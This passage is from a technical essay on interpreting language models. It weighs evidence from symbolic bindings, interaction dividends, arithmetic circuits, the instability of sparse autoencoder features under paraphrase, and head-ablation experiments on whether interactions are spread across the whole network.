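McCoy and colleagues tested whether the network represents symbols and roles separately or stores each combination, such as "cats as subject", as one unit. They fitted the formula without some combinations, then tried it on inputs that contained them. If symbols and roles were not separate, the formula could do no better than put n unfamiliar symbols into n empty places at random, which would be right with probability 1/n!, or one time in six for three symbols. It did substantially better than that on every GPT-OSS task except arithmetic.

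These interventions act on a large model's own representations, and they show that symbols play a causal role in its behaviour. But they leave much of the computation unexplained. The task-specific roles come from a parser that the researchers wrote, so the formula starts with the subject noun already labelled. McCoy and colleagues say they are describing the structure of the vectors, not how the network produces them, and they leave the question of how later stages process the vectors to future work.

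The symbols are also not AND interactions between words. A binding such as "polite, modifying the subject" pairs one word with a place in a structure, whereas an AND term assigns a number to several words from one input. We can see the difference by computing dividends for the representation itself. Let the value function be any entry of the vector for "cats chase dogs", and let masking a word delete its term from the sum. If masking a word doesn't change the roles of the others, each word adds the same amount whatever else is visible, so the dividend of every pair and of the triple is zero. Under that assumption, a representation that fits the formula perfectly contains no interactions, and any interactions in the model's output must come from what it does with the representation afterwards.

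Bindings, unlike dividends, also carry over to new sentences. The vector for "polite, modifying the subject" lets a researcher predict what GPT-OSS will do when the adjective moves. The dividends of one sentence cover only versions of it with words blanked out, so they don't predict what the model will do when the words are reordered. Zhang, Ren and Lou propose a future "communicative learning", in which people would inspect and adjust a network's logic through its interactions. Changing one interaction and getting the predicted change in behaviour would be evidence comparable to McCoy and colleagues' edits.

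### Arithmetic by many routes

Language models don't seem to have a tidy symbolic procedure for arithmetic, the task where one would most expect to find one. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin et al.) traces a model's answers to a large set of neurons that each apply a rough rule, such as responding when the answer lies in a certain range. No single rule is enough, but together they favour the right number. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) describes parallel pathways in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model adds 36 and 59, one pathway estimates the size of the sum while another works out the last digit, and the two together give 95.

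This does not necessarily count against sparse interactions. Suppose we can mask each digit separately, the last-digit pathway adds 4 to the score for "95" when both last digits are visible, and the size pathway adds 3 when both first digits are visible. The only non-zero dividends are 4 for the last digits and 3 for the first digits, which match the two pathways exactly. A real estimate of size would respond gradually to each digit, so the match would be less clean, but a short list of interactions might still describe the model well.

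The match disappears if the model reads each number as a single token, because there is then only one pair of inputs, and its dividend of 7 combines the effects of both pathways. The same happens with Nikankin and colleagues' neurons. If a hundred of them apply overlapping rules to the same two numbers, their effects add up to one score, so the list of interactions looks simplest where the mechanism has the most parts. The finding therefore counts more against reading each interaction as one step than against sparsity.

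Arithmetic was also where DISCOVER did worst in GPT-OSS, with the largest drop in accuracy and no clear success on unfamiliar combinations. That result might come from a collection of special-purpose rules or from noise, which McCoy and colleagues mention as a possible reason for such failures.

### How reliable are the internal features?

Much of this internal evidence depends on a second network. A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers train a substitute whose parts are easier to label. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. A transcoder does the same for the output of one of the model's processing steps. Anthropic's account of addition comes from a transcoder, so it describes Claude only to the extent that the transcoder imitates it.

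The features aren't fixed units of the model, either. Leask and colleagues (2025) found that a larger autoencoder finds features that a smaller one missed, and that a further autoencoder can split a feature into smaller ones. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, cite results showing that autoencoders trained on the same model and data learn different features. They also cite results showing that autoencoders trained on a network with random weights get interpretability scores similar to those of autoencoders trained on a trained network.

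Ladner and Althoff tested whether the same features stay active when a sentence is paraphrased, by comparing the 20 most active features before and after the change. Their overlap measure is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one, so an overlap of 0.37 means that about 11 of the 20 features are on both lists. The table gives averages over layers for five of the nine substitutes they tested.

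| Substitute | One word replaced by a synonym | All earlier content words replaced | Whole sentence rephrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2, transcoder | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B, autoencoder | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, autoencoder | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Qwen 1.5B, autoencoder | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

They summarize these results as a drop in overlap of 73% for a single synonym and 95% for a full rephrasing. Those figures match the worst layer of the worst substitute, GPT-2's autoencoder. The loss is smaller elsewhere, but still large for anyone who wants to get a stable explanation from the features. The overlaps are also upper bounds, because the search may have missed a more damaging paraphrase.

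Part of the instability comes from the model. GPT-2 changed its next-word prediction for 21% of the single-synonym paraphrases, the mildest kind. A good explanation should change when the model's output does. Dictionary synonyms can also change the meaning of the text. In Ladner and Althoff's main example, features about workplace culture replace features about growing a pathogen.

They then retrained GPT-2's autoencoder to stay close to the model under such changes, which lowered their upper bound on the error by about 90%. Even so, they could guarantee that a feature would survive every allowed change for only two or three of the 20 features, which they attributed to the model's own fragility.

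The masking experiments showed that interaction scores were also unstable when researchers changed a prompt's template. If a sentence's list of interactions conflicted with its list of features, we would have no firm reason to trust one over the other.

Researchers disagree about how serious the problem is. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that a language model's own neurons are sparse, easy to describe and predictable, which would make the substitutes unnecessary. Cammarata goes further in an informal companion essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that researchers misread the early evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons, and that ordinary architectural improvements make 99% to 100% of the neurons in an image model's last layer easy to interpret. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis.

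Two of the largest interpretability teams are less hopeful about full explanations. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more immediate problems. At Anthropic, Lindsey writes that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proven difficult, although the team's change of direction also reflects a growing need to investigate misbehaviour in current models. Failing to find a word interaction inside a language model is therefore weak evidence that it isn't there, because nobody has a complete list of the model's mechanisms to check.

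### Do interactions belong to the whole network?

Zhang, Ren and Lou would reply that this search is pointless because the whole network encodes each interaction. They add that interactions transfer between inputs and between models, while individual neurons do not, and suggest that interactions may therefore be the more fundamental description.

They report no experiment on neurons to support the comparison, which is also uneven. Two models given the same prompt have the same input words, so we can check whether both have an interaction between the third word and the fifth. But neuron 500 in one model doesn't correspond to neuron 500 in another. To compare neurons fairly, we would first have to match them by what they respond to.

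The reply has two possible meanings. One is only that interaction scores come from the output, which the whole network produces. That is true of every network, even HarsanyiNet, where we can point to the units behind each score, so no experiment could count against it.

It becomes testable if it means that each interaction depends a little on a great many parts of the network and heavily on none. To find out, we can remove one part, run all the masked inputs again and recompute the dividends. By linearity, the change in a group's dividend is the dividend of the change in output, so this measures how much the removal affects each interaction. The adding and flipping networks for "not bad" show what we could learn. Both have a unit that holds the sentiment of "bad". Setting it to zero gives these dividends:

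| Network | Intact: "not", "bad", pair | Sentiment unit removed: "not", "bad", pair |
|---|---|---|
| Adding | −1, −2, 4 | −1, 0, 4 |
| Flipping | −1, −2, 4 | −1, 0, 0 |

After the removal, the adding network keeps its interaction because a separate unit supplies the 4, while the flipping network loses its interaction because it has no sentiment left to reverse. The same-v argument doesn't apply, since the new scores depend on what happens inside the network as well as on its original outputs.

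The experiment is feasible on a small model. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so removing each in turn and running 1,024 masked versions of a prompt takes about 147,000 runs. If removing a few heads erased one interaction without affecting the others, that interaction would be located in those heads. Zhang, Ren and Lou's view would gain support if removing any head slightly weakened every interaction. Removing one of two interchangeable heads may change nothing, because the other acts as a backup, so researchers would also have to remove heads in groups, or restore them one at a time as in denoising.

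Existing studies suggest an answer between one neuron and the whole network. *Identifying Semantic Induction Heads to Understand In-Context Learning* (2024) looked for attention heads that encode grammatical and semantic relations between words. For each type of relation, about 5 to 15 heads encoded it frequently across different inputs, and some heads encoded several relations.

How spread out a behaviour looks also depends on how we divide the network. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits a language model's weights into components and writes each attention score as a sum of interactions between pairs of them. Many of the model's heads attend to the previous word, so this behaviour looks distributed when we study the model head by head. But removing a single weight component sharply reduced attention to recent words in every head that had attended to them strongly, while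 removing others of the same type had no noticeable effect.

This makes the whole-network reply much easier to refute than to confirm. Researchers can refute it by finding one small set of components that carries an interaction. To confirm it, they would have to rule out heads, neurons, directions and weight components, and someone could always propose another way to divide the network.
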